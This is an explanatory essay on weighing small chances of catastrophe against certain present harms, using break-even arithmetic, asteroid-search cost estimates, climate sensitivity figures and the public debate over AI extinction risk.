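# Whether a Small Chance of Future Catastrophe Should Outweigh Certain Harm Today

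## The argument and the terms it uses

Spending on safety often means choosing between reducing a harm that is already happening and preparing for a disaster that may never come. A health ministry can buy bed nets for children who will otherwise catch malaria this year, or stockpile masks for a pandemic that may be fifty years away. Many ethicists, economists and risk analysts hold that an unlikely disaster can still deserve the money because the loss would be so large. Asteroids and climate change are the usual examples. Critics answer that talk of distant disaster draws attention and money away from people who are suffering now.

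The dispute is older than artificial intelligence (AI), but AI has intensified it. In May 2023 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a single sentence, which Undark printed in full, calling the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. The dispute intensified again in September 2026, when a 27-year-old researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Ball recounts in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%. People who accept that figure do not think the chance is small, so the AI dispute is partly about how likely the disaster is and partly about what to do if it is unlikely.

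### The premises

Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion. Each raises a question of its own.

1. *A disaster has some probability of happening.* How much weight does a probability deserve when it is very small, or when nobody can estimate it well?
2. *The loss would be far larger than the present harm.* Is it larger by enough to make up for the low probability, and does a loss count for less because it lies in the future?
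3. *Effort can lower the probability.* What would more spending achieve? A terrible risk that nobody can reduce is no reason to spend anything.
4. *Effort is limited.* Does concern for possible disasters really take money and attention from present harms? If there were enough for both, there would be little to argue about.
5. *So some effort should go to the disaster before the certain harm is dealt with.* Do people who are suffering now have a stronger claim to help than the arithmetic gives them?

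The conclusion does not follow from the four premises alone, because they are statements of fact, or close to it, and the conclusion is about what someone ought to do. The argument also needs a moral rule, roughly that effort should go where it prevents the most expected harm, whoever would suffer it. A critic can accept all four premises and still reject that rule.

### Losses, probabilities and the value of a life

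*Certain harm* here means harm that is happening now, or will happen with near certainty unless someone acts, such as next year's deaths from malaria. *Expected loss* is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (Sandman, 2016) compares two hazards with the same expected loss. One kills 50 people a year, scattered across a country. The other has a one-in-ten chance of killing all 5,000 people in a single neighborhood at some point in the next decade, which is an expected loss of 500 deaths per decade, or 50 a year. Sandman, who advises organizations on how to talk about risk, expects people to tolerate the scattered deaths but not the threat to the neighborhood. When something is both awful and unlikely, people tend to focus on one of those facts and overlook the other.

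An expected loss is only as reliable as the probability used to calculate it. Sandman traces the history of one such probability, a 0.1% yearly chance of human extinction. The Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, had assumed the figure for a model. In 2016 the Global Priorities Project presented it as an estimate and concluded that a typical person was over five times more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. *The Atlantic* based an article on the comparison, and the group later published a correction.

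*Risk reduction* is the amount by which an action lowers the probability of a disaster, in percentage points. A program that cuts the probability from 1% to 0.9% achieves a risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points, and so does one that cuts it from 50% to 49.9%. If the disaster would kill 5 billion people, each program prevents 5 million expected deaths. The starting probability does not affect this result, so a high estimate of a risk does not by itself justify spending money to reduce it.

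Governments compare deaths with dollars using the *value of a statistical life*, the sum they assign to preventing one death. This sum comes from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying, according to the EPA, the US environmental regulator. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives the current American figure as $14.2 million, in 2025 prices and incomes. If 100,000 people each paid $142 to lower their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would pay $14.2 million in total, and the change would save one of them on average.

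Two further terms describe the size of the disaster. A *global catastrophe* kills a large share of humanity. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, set the threshold at 5 billion deaths, which a nuclear war followed by worldwide famine might reach. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. A war that killed 5 billion people would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt, even over a thousand years. The distinction greatly affects estimates of probability. Shulman and Thornley report that the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years at about 5%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by one at about 0.1%.

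These terms are still used loosely. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which Pielke quotes in *Global Existential Risks*, limits "existential risk" to extinction, a narrower definition than Ord's. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found people on both sides of the AI debate using "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. Readers should therefore check which disaster a given probability refers to.

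### Three criticisms that often travel together

Critics of the argument make three claims, often together. The first is that the future risk is not real, or is too improbable to deserve attention. The second is that the risk is real but deserves lower priority than present harm. The third is that attention to the risk hurts people now.

Imagine a town with lead in its water pipes and an old dam upstream.

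- Engineers inspect the dam and find it sound. The risk is not real, so there is nothing to rank, and a single afternoon's inspection has hurt nobody.
- The engineers find a slight weakness that would cost the town's whole budget to repair. The risk is real, but the pipes should come first. The council replaces them on schedule, so the discussion of the dam has again hurt nobody.
- The dam is close to failing and deserves to come first. But the council spends a year on hearings about it, forgets the pipes, and children go on drinking lead. Here attention to the dam does harm, although the danger is real and the priority is right.

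The last case matters most for the dispute about AI. A town that neglects its pipes because its attention is on the dam should have handled the dam without that neglect if it could, but the harm from the neglect is not evidence that the dam is safe.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, combined two of the claims in a 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote. She called the destruction of humanity by AI "very unlikely and speculative" and said that concentrating on it "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". Her second claim is the *distraction argument*, which holds that attention to possible disasters reduces attention to present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this argument in survey experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper,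 AI is not going to kill all humans*, also denies the risk but objects to the warnings for a different reason. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, thinks that a decade of warnings has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors hear that the technology is mighty and put in more money. This could be true even if the warnings distracted nobody from present harms.

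The claim about priority seldom appears alone. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply on the website fast.ai to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, comes close to making only that claim. It argues that global priorities should be urgent as well as important, and that in 2023 a pandemic, the war in Ukraine and climate change were all more pressing than extinction by AI.

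### Acemoglu, *Nature* and a reply

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel prize in 2024, made the critics' case in the *Washington Post* in 2021. Scott Alexander's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, on Astral Codex Ten, quotes the main passages. Acemoglu wrote that people should be afraid "not of what AI might become, but of what it is now". He said the systems of the time did not "involve anything close to true reasoning" but were already threatening jobs and helping authoritarian governments. He urged people to give up their fear of a malevolent superintelligence and deal with the damage AI was doing at the time.

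Acemoglu made a more careful case in *The AI safety debate is all wrong* (2024), a syndicated article in the Oman Observer. The article still called progress toward artificial general intelligence, a system that outdoes people at most mental tasks, "highly unlikely", and attributed some of the talk about it to hype that brings the industry talent and investment. But its main argument does not depend on that forecast. If such a system arrives in 2040, some company or government will already control nearly as capable machines in 2039, and could use them to destroy democracy without any machine escaping control. Human misuse is therefore the more immediate danger. This is a good reason to worry about who controls AI, but a weaker reason to put present harm first, since the misuse in 2039 is also a possible future disaster.

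By August 2026 Acemoglu had changed his view of what AI can do. Interviewed by Lichtenberg (2026) for *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, he praised AI's mathematical proofs and said that only people with their heads in the sand could still think the models merely string plausible words together. He still worried about jobs and democracy, and he still called for redirecting the technology.

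"Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a *Nature* editorial from June 2023, makes a similar argument. It says that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and contrasts them with "serious discussion about actual risks". It compares the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand" that hides the real issues, and argues that the picture of an all-powerful machine "works to the advantage of tech firms" by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. These objections concern the effects of the warnings and don't address whether the warnings are true.

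The fullest reply to the editorial is *Big bang, low bar*, by the Cambridge philosopher Price (2024). The title is a slogan for a rule of safety engineering, that the worse a possible failure is, "the more improbable it needs to be, before we can safely ignore it". The rule is based on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. An emergency room admits many patients whose chest pain turns out to be harmless, because sending home one patient with a real heart attack is much worse. A criminal court, by contrast, requires strong evidence to convict, because convicting an innocent person is considered worse than acquitting a guilty one. Price argues that when the possible mistake is wrongly dismissing a threat to eight billion people, the burden of proof falls on those who want to dismiss it.

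Price illustrates the point with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the booster seals fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers estimated the actual risk at nearer 1 in 100. For a technology that might threaten the species, Price takes the safety of commercial flying, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk. Price argues that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to be sure the risk was below that limit. Price concedes that there are major figures in AI on both sides, and does not claim that the warnings are correct.

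Alexander's objection to Acemoglu is that present harm does not disprove future harm. Nobody would cite this year's wildfires as proof that climate change cannot cause famine by 2100. The logic is sound, but the objection is a little unfair to Acemoglu, whose remark about reasoning was at least the beginning of an argument that the danger was remote. Price's rule is also limited, because it identifies which risks a government may not ignore but not how much to spend on them.

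### What "outweigh" can mean

How much to spend depends on what it means for a possible disaster to outweigh a certain harm. Suppose a foundation spends $99 million a year on malaria and $1 million on preventing pandemics, and then receives another $10 million. "Outweigh" can mean any of these:

- *Taking all of the next dollar.* The whole $10 million goes to pandemics, and so does whatever comes after it, until some other use of the money does more good.
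- *Taking a larger share.* Pandemics get more than their present 1%. If $3 million of the new money went to them, their share would rise to about 3.6%.
- *Taking some share.* Pandemics keep their $1 million, even if all the new money goes to malaria.

Defenders who address the public usually mean that preventing future catastrophe should get some share of attention and resources. The Center for AI Safety called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority "alongside" other large-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Price wants people to care about near and distant risks together, and Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, suggest that work on AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. Shulman and Thornley want a larger share. They argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes than they do, and that the interests of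 people alive today are enough to justify it.

Critics more often have the first meaning in mind, that preventing the disaster should get all the effort. Mitchell, for example, objected to "putting all the focus" on existential threats. Shulman and Thornley themselves warn that one well-known argument does lead to such a position. It rests on the enormous number of people who might live in the future, and it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation for tiny reductions in risk. They think no democratic government could act on it. But the five-step argument supports only some effort, and objecting to total priority for the disaster does not show that it deserves no effort. Acemoglu told readers to stop worrying about superintelligence, and *Nature*'s editors told them to stop talking about doomsday. Both were recommending almost no effort, which takes a stronger case than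 showing that present harms are serious.

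## How a small chance is compared with a certain loss

Someone choosing between a possible disaster and a certain harm can count the lives that each use of the money would save on average. Spending on the disaster saves more lives when:

*risk reduction × lives at stake > budget ÷ cost of saving one life*

Spending money to make a disaster less likely breaks even when the number of deaths it is expected to prevent equals the number of people the same money would save if it went to something reliable, such as a good health charity.

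A charity that saves a life for every $4,000 would save 250,000 people with $1 billion. To prevent as many expected deaths from a disaster that would kill all 8 billion people alive, a program would have to cut the disaster's probability by 250,000 divided by 8 billion, which is about 0.003 percentage points, or 1 in 32,000. A program that achieves a larger cut for $1 billion saves more lives in expectation than the charity does. The break-even cut is larger if the disaster would kill fewer people, rising to about 0.013 percentage points for one that would kill 1.9 billion.

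Under the rule, a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million people is worth exactly as much as saving one person for certain. Many people doubt this equivalence when the chance is very small. The rule also gives every death equal weight, wherever and whenever it happens.

### What it costs to save a life

The $4,000 in the example is a realistic price. GiveWell, an American nonprofit that looks for the programs that save the most lives per dollar, publishes current figures in *Our Top Charities*. Saving a life costs about $3,500 with vitamin A supplements, $4,000 with preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 with cash incentives for childhood vaccination, and $5,500 with mosquito nets. These are averages over grants from 2022 to 2024. For $1 billion and 8 billion lives, the break-even reduction is about 0.0036 percentage points at $3,500 per life and 0.0023 at $5,500.

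A net costs about $6, so $5,500 buys roughly 900 of them. On average, one of these nets saves a life, and nearly all the others go to households where nobody would have died without one. Each net has only a small chance of saving a life, but the charity's result is close to certain because a great many small chances add up to a fairly predictable total. Spending to guard against a single disaster is one chance, and it will most likely save nobody. The break-even rule does not account for this difference.

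The cost of saving a life also rises as a charity spends more, because it funds the best opportunities first. In a guide to its estimates, GiveWell (2021) gives an invented example in which the first $1 million of nets goes to the areas with the most malaria and saves 200 people at $5,000 each. The next $2 million goes to areas with less malaria and saves 250 people, so later donors pay $8,000 for each life saved.

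Charities have absorbed more than $1 billion at around $4,000 a life, but over sixteen years. GiveWell estimates that the $1.45 billion it directed to its current top charities between 2009 and 2024 will save about 340,000 people, or one for every $4,300. In 2025 alone it directed $427 million to all its programs, which it expects to save 86,000 lives. According to GiveWell's *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs*, an appeal from November 2026, its grants for 2026 should exceed $1 billion. GiveWell expects future grants to do somewhat less good per dollar, and warns that the decline could be quick if funding grows rapidly. If an extra $1 billion saved lives at $8,000 each, it would save 125,000 people, half as many as at $4,000. The break-even reduction would also fall by half, making spending on disasters easier to justify.

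### Why the reduction counts and not the level of risk

The rule depends on how much the spending reduces the risk, not on the starting probability, so even spending on a very unlikely disaster can satisfy it. If the disaster has a 0.01% chance of happening and $1 billion would halve that chance, the risk falls by 0.005 percentage points, which is enough for the spending to do better than the charity.

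A program cannot remove more risk than there is. To reach the break-even reduction of 0.003 percentage points, it would need to remove about one part in 3,200 of a 10% risk, or nearly a third of a 0.01% risk. If the risk is below 1 in 32,000, even removing it completely for $1 billion would save fewer of the people now alive than the charity would.

A "20% reduction" in risk can mean a relative cut, such as from 10% to 8%, or an absolute one, such as from 30% to 10% (Thorstad 2023, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*). The break-even rule needs the absolute figure. Suppose a $1 billion program would cut extinction risk by a relative 1%. If the risk starts at 10%, the program removes 0.1 percentage points and beats the charity by a factor of about thirty. If the risk starts at 0.01%, it removes only 0.0001 percentage points and falls short of the charity by a factor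 of about thirty.

The philosopher Joel Marks thinks governments make a different mistake about asteroids and comets, by focusing on probability and neglecting the size of the loss. Marks (2022) argues in *The Worst Case* that planetary defense concentrates on objects that could destroy a city, like the one that exploded over Tunguska in Siberia in 1908, because those are the most likely to hit. Objects about 10 km across, the size of the one that probably killed off the dinosaurs, get much less attention although they could end civilization. One of those might first be seen less than a year before it hit, too late to start building a spacecraft, so Marks wants nuclear explosives ready for launch.

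Marks is right that probability alone is a poor guide. But probability and size together give only the expected loss, and a decision also requires an estimate of what the remedy would do. Marks concedes that nuclear explosives are themselves a global hazard. If keeping them ready raised the chance of nuclear war by more than it lowered the chance of a fatal impact, the overall risk would increase.

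### What the asteroid search bought

Asteroids are the best test of the rule, because astronomers know roughly how often large ones hit the Earth. Since the 1990s they have tracked the asteroids that come near the Earth to find any that will hit it. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, a working draft from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, estimated the cost of this search per life it could be expected to save. The formula divides the cost by the product of the probability of an impact, the number of deaths it would cause, and the chance that advance warning would prevent those deaths.

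- *Cost: $600 million.* This is a rough total for the search up to about 2019.
- *Probability of an impact: 1 in 5,000 per century.* This covers objects between 1 and 10 km across, and it comes from the record of past impacts. It deliberately leaves out what the search discovered, because the question is what the search was worth before anyone knew the result.
- *Deaths: 1.9 billion.* A NASA report of 1992 estimated that such an impact could kill a quarter of the world's population, which Newberry took to be 7.5 billion on average over the century.
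- *Chance that warning prevents the deaths: 1 in 20.* Warning might allow people to deflect the object, or to build shelters and store food. Newberry calls the figure a placeholder.

Without a search, the expected loss is 1.9 billion deaths divided by 5,000, or 380,000 per century. Warning would prevent one in twenty of those deaths, or 19,000. Dividing $600 million by 19,000 gives about $31,600 for each life saved.

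The break-even rule gives the same answer. Multiplying a 1 in 5,000 chance of an impact by a 1 in 20 chance that warning works gives a risk reduction of 1 in 100,000, or 0.001 percentage points. At $4,000 a life, $600 million given to charity would have saved 150,000 people. To match that, the search would have had to reduce the risk by about 0.008 percentage points, about eight times the reduction it achieved.

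Counting only present lives, the asteroid search was still a better use of money than much of what governments spend on safety, but a worse one than the best health charities. Newberry compares the search's cost per life saved with a value of a statistical life of around $9 million, and the US Department of Transportation now uses $14.2 million, so a safety regulation that saved lives at $31,600 each would pass easily. The best health charities save a life for between a sixth and a ninth of that cost.

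The two standards are so far apart because the government's figure reflects what Americans will pay to make their own lives slightly safer, while the charities work in countries where children still die for lack of a $6 net. The right standard depends on how the money would otherwise have been spent. If it would have gone to another American safety program, the search was probably the better choice. But a donor free to give anywhere could have saved more people with nets.

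The conclusion that the charities save lives more cheaply than asteroid warning is less certain than the conclusion that warning does so more cheaply than government spending, because an eightfold difference is small for an estimate this rough. If the chance that warning works were 2 in 5 instead of 1 in 20, the cost would drop to about $3,900 a life, level with the charities. Newberry does not try to estimate that chance precisely, on the grounds that the evidence is poor and that public discussion of how to deflect asteroids might be dangerous. In one encouraging test since then, NASA's DART mission deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid moon in 2022. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the crash changed the moon's speed by 2.6 millimeters per second. However, that moon was only about 150 meters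 across, and a 1 km asteroid with the same density would have about 300 times its mass.

The cost of the search is also uncertain. An earlier, lower official estimate was about $70 million, which would be about $3,700 per life saved, but Newberry warns that this estimate may leave out some costs.

### Adding future generations

The calculation so far includes only deaths from the impact and its aftermath. Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born, and Newberry made a second estimate that includes them. It covers objects of 10 km or more, which have about a 1 in 1.5 million chance of hitting the Earth per century. Newberry assumed that such an impact has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that 100 trillion (10¹⁴) people would otherwise live in the future. That is 10 billion people per century for a million years, about as long as mammal species tend to last.

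One percent of 10¹⁴ is a trillion lives. Multiplying by 1 in 1.5 million, and again by the 1 in 20 chance that warning works, gives about 33,000. At a cost of $600 million, the search saved a life for about $18,000. Fewer than three of those 33,000 are people alive today. The risk reduction is only 1 in 3 billion, and there are 8 billion people to protect, so counting present lives alone would put the price of preventing extinction this way at about $225 million a life. (An impact that size would also kill a great many people without causing extinction, and this version of the estimate leaves them out.)

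The total depends heavily on how many future people there are. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what people do now, and use the asteroid search as an example. They calculate that every $100 spent on the search saved 500 million lives on their main estimate of 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) future people. Their low estimate of 10¹⁸ people gives 500 lives, and their smallest, "restricted" estimate of 10¹⁴, which Newberry also used, gives 0.05. Their benchmark is a mosquito net program that saves a life for $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

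On Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate of the number of future people, the search therefore cost about $2,000 per life saved, which is twice as good as nets. Newberry assumes the same number of people but gets $18,000, which is several times worse than nets. The two figures differ because Greaves and MacAskill use a cost of $71 million up to 2012, while Newberry uses $600 million. On the two larger estimates, the difference in cost hardly matters. With 10¹⁸ future people, the search cost about 20 cents per life, and no plausible correction to NASA's budget would bring that anywhere near the $4,000 for nets.

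Such large numbers come mostly from small chances of an enormous population. Greaves and MacAskill point out that if someone assigns a one-in-a-billion chance to humanity filling the solar system, where 10²⁷ people might live in all, their expected number of future people is already 10¹⁸. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number, while a 1% chance of a much larger and longer-lived civilization can multiply it by a hundred.

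Thorstad thinks that calculations like these overstate the benefit of preventing one cause of extinction, because the others remain. Humanity might survive the asteroid and die out two centuries later from something else. If the total risk of extinction is the same in every century, humanity's expected number of further centuries is the chance of surviving a century divided by the chance of not surviving it. This gives four centuries at a risk of 20% per century, which is close to what several prominent researchers estimate for this century, and 99 centuries at a risk of 1%.

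Thorstad applied this reasoning to pandemics, but it also applies to asteroids. At 10 billion people per century, four centuries would contain 40 billion future lives instead of 100 trillion, which raises Newberry's $18,000 to $45 million. If the risk is 1% per century, the figure is about $1.8 million. The estimate of 100 trillion lives is right only if humanity is about as safe as a typical mammal species, with a risk of roughly 1 in 10,000 per century.

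The more dangerous people believe every century will be, the less they can expect humanity to gain by surviving any one danger. This is a problem for those who think the present is very dangerous. They usually answer that the danger is temporary, and that if humanity gets through the next century or two, the risk will drop to a very low level and stay there. In that case the expected gain from survival is very large again, but the argument now depends on a forecast about the distant future as well as on the arithmetic.

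A similar problem affects a well-known claim by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who calculated in 2013 that lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Bostrom assumed that 10¹⁶ people could live over the next billion years. The reduction is larger than it sounds because it applies to the risk over that whole period. Thorstad shows that for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk in each century would have to be below about two in a million, which no program run today could guarantee.

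### What another search would buy

By 2021 astronomers had tracked more than 95% of the near-Earth asteroids of 1 km or more, and none was on course to hit the Earth in the next century. Newberry puts the remaining probability of an impact at 1 in 120,000 per century for an object of 1 to 10 km, and 1 in 150 million for an asteroid of 10 km or more. Finding the remaining asteroids might cost another $1.2 billion. Newberry calculates that this would cost about $75,000 per life saved if only deaths from the impact count, and just under $1,800 if future generations also count.

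Both figures are too low because they leave out steps that the earlier estimates included. The $75,000 comes from dividing $1.2 billion by all of the roughly 16,000 remaining expected deaths, which assumes that finding an asteroid is enough to stop it. The search saves lives only if there is an asteroid to find and the warning works. A search that finds nothing shows people that they are safer than they thought, but it prevents no deaths. Including the 1 in 20 chance raises the cost to about $1.5 million per life saved.

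The second figure omits the same 1 in 20 chance and the 1% chance that an impact causes extinction. Including both multiplies the figure by 2,000, from $1,800 to $3.6 million. Greaves and MacAskill used Newberry's assumptions for this search and kept both factors. On their smallest estimate of the future's size, $100 buys about 0.00003 lives, or roughly $3.3 million each, which matches the corrected figure apart from rounding.

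| Search | Who counts | Cost of the search | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past, objects of 1–10 km (Newberry) | People killed by the impact | $600 million | $31,600 |
| Past, 10 km or more (Newberry) | 10¹⁴ future people | $600 million | $18,000 |
| Past, 10 km or more (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10¹⁴ future people | $71 million | $2,000 |
| Further, 1–10 km (Newberry, corrected) | People killed by the impact | $1.2 billion | $1.5 million |
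| Further, 10 km or more (Newberry, corrected) | 10¹⁴ future people | $1.2 billion | $3.6 million |

A further asteroid search is a much worse buy because the first one succeeded. For asteroids of 1 to 10 km, the remaining probability of an impact is 24 times smaller than the original probability, and the search costs twice as much. At $1.5 million per life saved, it would still be worthwhile for a government that values a life at $14.2 million, but a donor could save nearly 400 times as many people through a charity that saves a life for $4,000. Greaves and MacAskill accept that further searching doesn't beat bed nets on their smallest estimate. On their low estimate, it saves 0.3 lives per $100, about twelve times as many as nets do, and on their main estimate it saves 300,000 lives per $100.

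### The search for smaller asteroids

NASA now plans to search mostly for smaller objects, which arrive far more often. Nugent and colleagues estimated how often an asteroid of 140 meters or more hits the Earth. They simulated the paths of five million asteroids over 150 years, found that three hit, and scaled the result to the roughly 22,800 asteroids of that size thought to exist. This gave about 9 impacts per 100,000 years, or a chance of a little under 1% per century. The estimate is rough, because one fewer or one more hit in the simulation would have changed the 9 to 6 or 12. Two other recent studies that they cite estimate 4 impacts per 100,000 years.

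Astronomers have found a little under half of these asteroids. For objects larger than about 100 meters, *A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors* (2025) puts the share found at 26–34%. To find more, NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, which it plans to launch no earlier than September 2027 (NASA 2026). In July 2026 GAO, which audits federal spending for the US Congress, reported that the project was within its budget, which includes $1.23 billion for development. Newberry's figure of $1.2 billion is almost the same, but it was for finding the last of the large asteroids.

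The break-even rule gives the average number of people these smaller impacts would have to kill for the telescope to be worth its cost. At $4,000 a life, charities could save about 307,000 people with $1.23 billion. None of the asteroids already found has a meaningful chance of hitting the Earth, and the chance that one of the others will hit is about 0.5% per century. Even if the telescope found every one of them and warning always prevented every death, an average impact would have to kill more than 60 million people for the telescope to do as well as the charities. Under the US government's standard of $14.2 million a life, an average of about 18,000 deaths would be enough. Both thresholds would be higher if the telescope missed some asteroids or if warning sometimes failed.

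The average death toll is hard to estimate because the outcomes vary so much. Nugent and colleagues note that an asteroid of 140 to 200 meters could fall in the ocean and kill nobody, and that one of 180 to 200 meters has a small chance of affecting a million people if it hits a crowded region. The largest asteroids could affect everyone on Earth. On those figures, an average of 18,000 deaths is easy to believe, since one impact that killed 2 million people would produce that average even if more than a hundred others killed nobody, but an average of 60 million is much harder to believe. The telescope therefore probably passes the government's test and fails the charities' test, as the first search did on Newberry's figures.

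## What the asteroid and climate comparisons show and where they fail

Asteroids come up more often as a comparison than as a danger in their own right. The argument is that anyone would want to stop an asteroid, so anyone should want to stop the disaster under discussion. One well-known version of the comparison is about when to start work, and another is about how likely a disaster must be to justify a very large effort.

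### Russell on when to start

The AI researcher Andrew Ng once compared worrying about superintelligent AI to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). He argued that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, governments would start an emergency project at once rather than wait until 2068, because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take.

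The latest safe starting date is the date of the disaster minus the time needed to prepare. If an asteroid is due to hit in 2069 and stopping it takes 10 years, work can wait until 2059, but if it takes 40 years, work has to start by 2029. Someone who doesn't know which is right should plan for the longer time. An excerpt from *Climate Shock* (Wagner and Weitzman, 2015) cites a National Academy study that allowed ten years of research just to launch a first deflection test.

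Russell's asteroid is certain to hit, so the comparison answers the objection that a disaster is too distant to worry about, but not the objection that it is too unlikely. Ng's joke about overpopulation on Mars implied both, since nobody expects billions of people to move there. Russell replied that the world is already putting huge resources into more capable AI. He thought a closer comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there.

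Early work can also be wasted. Engineers know what an asteroid is and how it moves, while people preparing for a new technology may not know what they need to prevent. Alexander granted that this may be the strongest reason to work only on present problems in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* (2021), which answers readers' objections to his reply to Acemoglu, but he thought some precautions were worth taking anyway. Programmers in 1970 could not have predicted the computers of 2000, but they could have predicted that storing years as two digits would cause trouble, and using four would have prevented a rush to rewrite code in 1999. The example is a better argument for cheap precautions than for an expensive emergency project against a danger that nobody can yet describe.

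### Wagner and Weitzman on how likely is likely enough

In *Climate Change*, an article drawn from their book, Wagner and Weitzman imagine an asteroid that would alter civilization and has a 5% chance of hitting the Earth in ten years. They expect people "would surely pull out all the stops" to deflect it. If the same asteroid were a century away, people might spend a few more years arguing about what to do, but they would not wait 90 years on the theory that the last decade would be enough. Learning that the chance was 4% instead of 5% would not change their minds.

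Wagner and Weitzman then put the chance of a climate catastrophe at slightly more than 10%, about twice the asteroid's. They define catastrophe as eventual warming of 6°C or more, and they think few people would doubt that this would be a disaster for the whole planet. If a 5% chance of an asteroid strike justifies an all-out effort, a 10% chance of climate catastrophe should too.

The 10% estimate now looks too high. It combines a forecast of emissions with an estimate of *climate sensitivity*, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Before industrialization, the carbon dioxide level was about 280 parts per million. A rise to 700 would be about 1.3 doublings, so 6°C of warming would require a sensitivity of about 4.5°C. A rise to 550 would be slightly less than one doubling, so the same warming would require a sensitivity of more than 6°C. Lower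 emissions forecasts and evidence against a high sensitivity therefore both greatly reduce the estimated chance of extreme warming.

For 40 years scientists gave 1.5 to 4.5°C as the likely range for climate sensitivity, but in 2020 a major assessment narrowed it to 2.6 to 3.9°C. Forecasts of emissions have also fallen since 2015. In April 2026 the team that designs scenarios for the next generation of climate models labeled three high-emission scenarios implausible, according to Dayboro.au's *The Quiet Revision, Part Two* (2026), a commentary by a critic of climate alarm. Slides from Columbia Business School, where Wagner teaches, describe a middle scenario as the most probable.

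In *Good news on climate change*, Ackva and Halstead conclude that these two kinds of change have substantially reduced the chance of 6°C of warming. They disagree about how high the chance is now, but agree that it has fallen and by what proportion. A fall from 5% to 4% might make no difference to policy, as Wagner and Weitzman say of their asteroid, but a fall from 10% to 1% would cut the expected loss from such warming by nine-tenths.

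Wagner did not think the news weakened the case for cutting emissions. In *Climate Alarm is Not Alarmism*, he called the narrower range both good news and bad, and argued that even middling predictions were bad enough to require immediate cuts. The new range rules out much of the mild warming people had hoped for as well as much of the extreme warming they had feared. In *Updating climate beliefs based on latest IPCC report points to increased willingness*, Freeman, Groom, Wagner and colleagues studied a similar narrowing in the reports of the UN's climate panel. Taken at face value, the newer range would make a policymaker less willing to act. But they found that a policymaker left unconvinced by the older evidence might become more willing after combining it with the new evidence.

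The case for climate action also holds for warming below 6°C. Climate scientist Carl-Friedrich Schleussner, quoted in Deseret News (2026), points out that half a degree "makes a really big difference" in a region already short of water and politically unstable. This argument is stronger than the asteroid comparison because it concerns likely damage.

### What happened with asteroid 2024 YR4

Nobody has yet had to respond to an asteroid like Wagner and Weitzman's, but in early 2025 space agencies faced a smaller one. Borzych (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, reconstructed the episode for NASA from interviews with 36 specialists and about 900 emails. A telescope in Chile found the asteroid on December 27, 2024, two days after its closest approach to Earth. Astronomers estimated it was 40 to 90 meters across, large enough to devastate a city but too small to threaten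 civilization. The first calculations gave it about a 0.05% chance of hitting Earth on December 22, 2032.

| Date | Chance of impact | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | 0.05% | Observatories make further observations |
| January 21–22, 2025 | About 0.5% | NASA's asteroid specialists warn senior staff that the chance may reach 1% |
| January 27–30 | 1% to 1.3% | NASA tells other US agencies, and the UN tells its member states |
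| January 31–February 5 | 1.3% to 1.6% | Space agencies decide that it is too early to recommend missions |
| February 18 | 3.1% | Astronomers keep tracking the asteroid with large telescopes |
| February 24 | 0.004% | Astronomers announce the all-clear |

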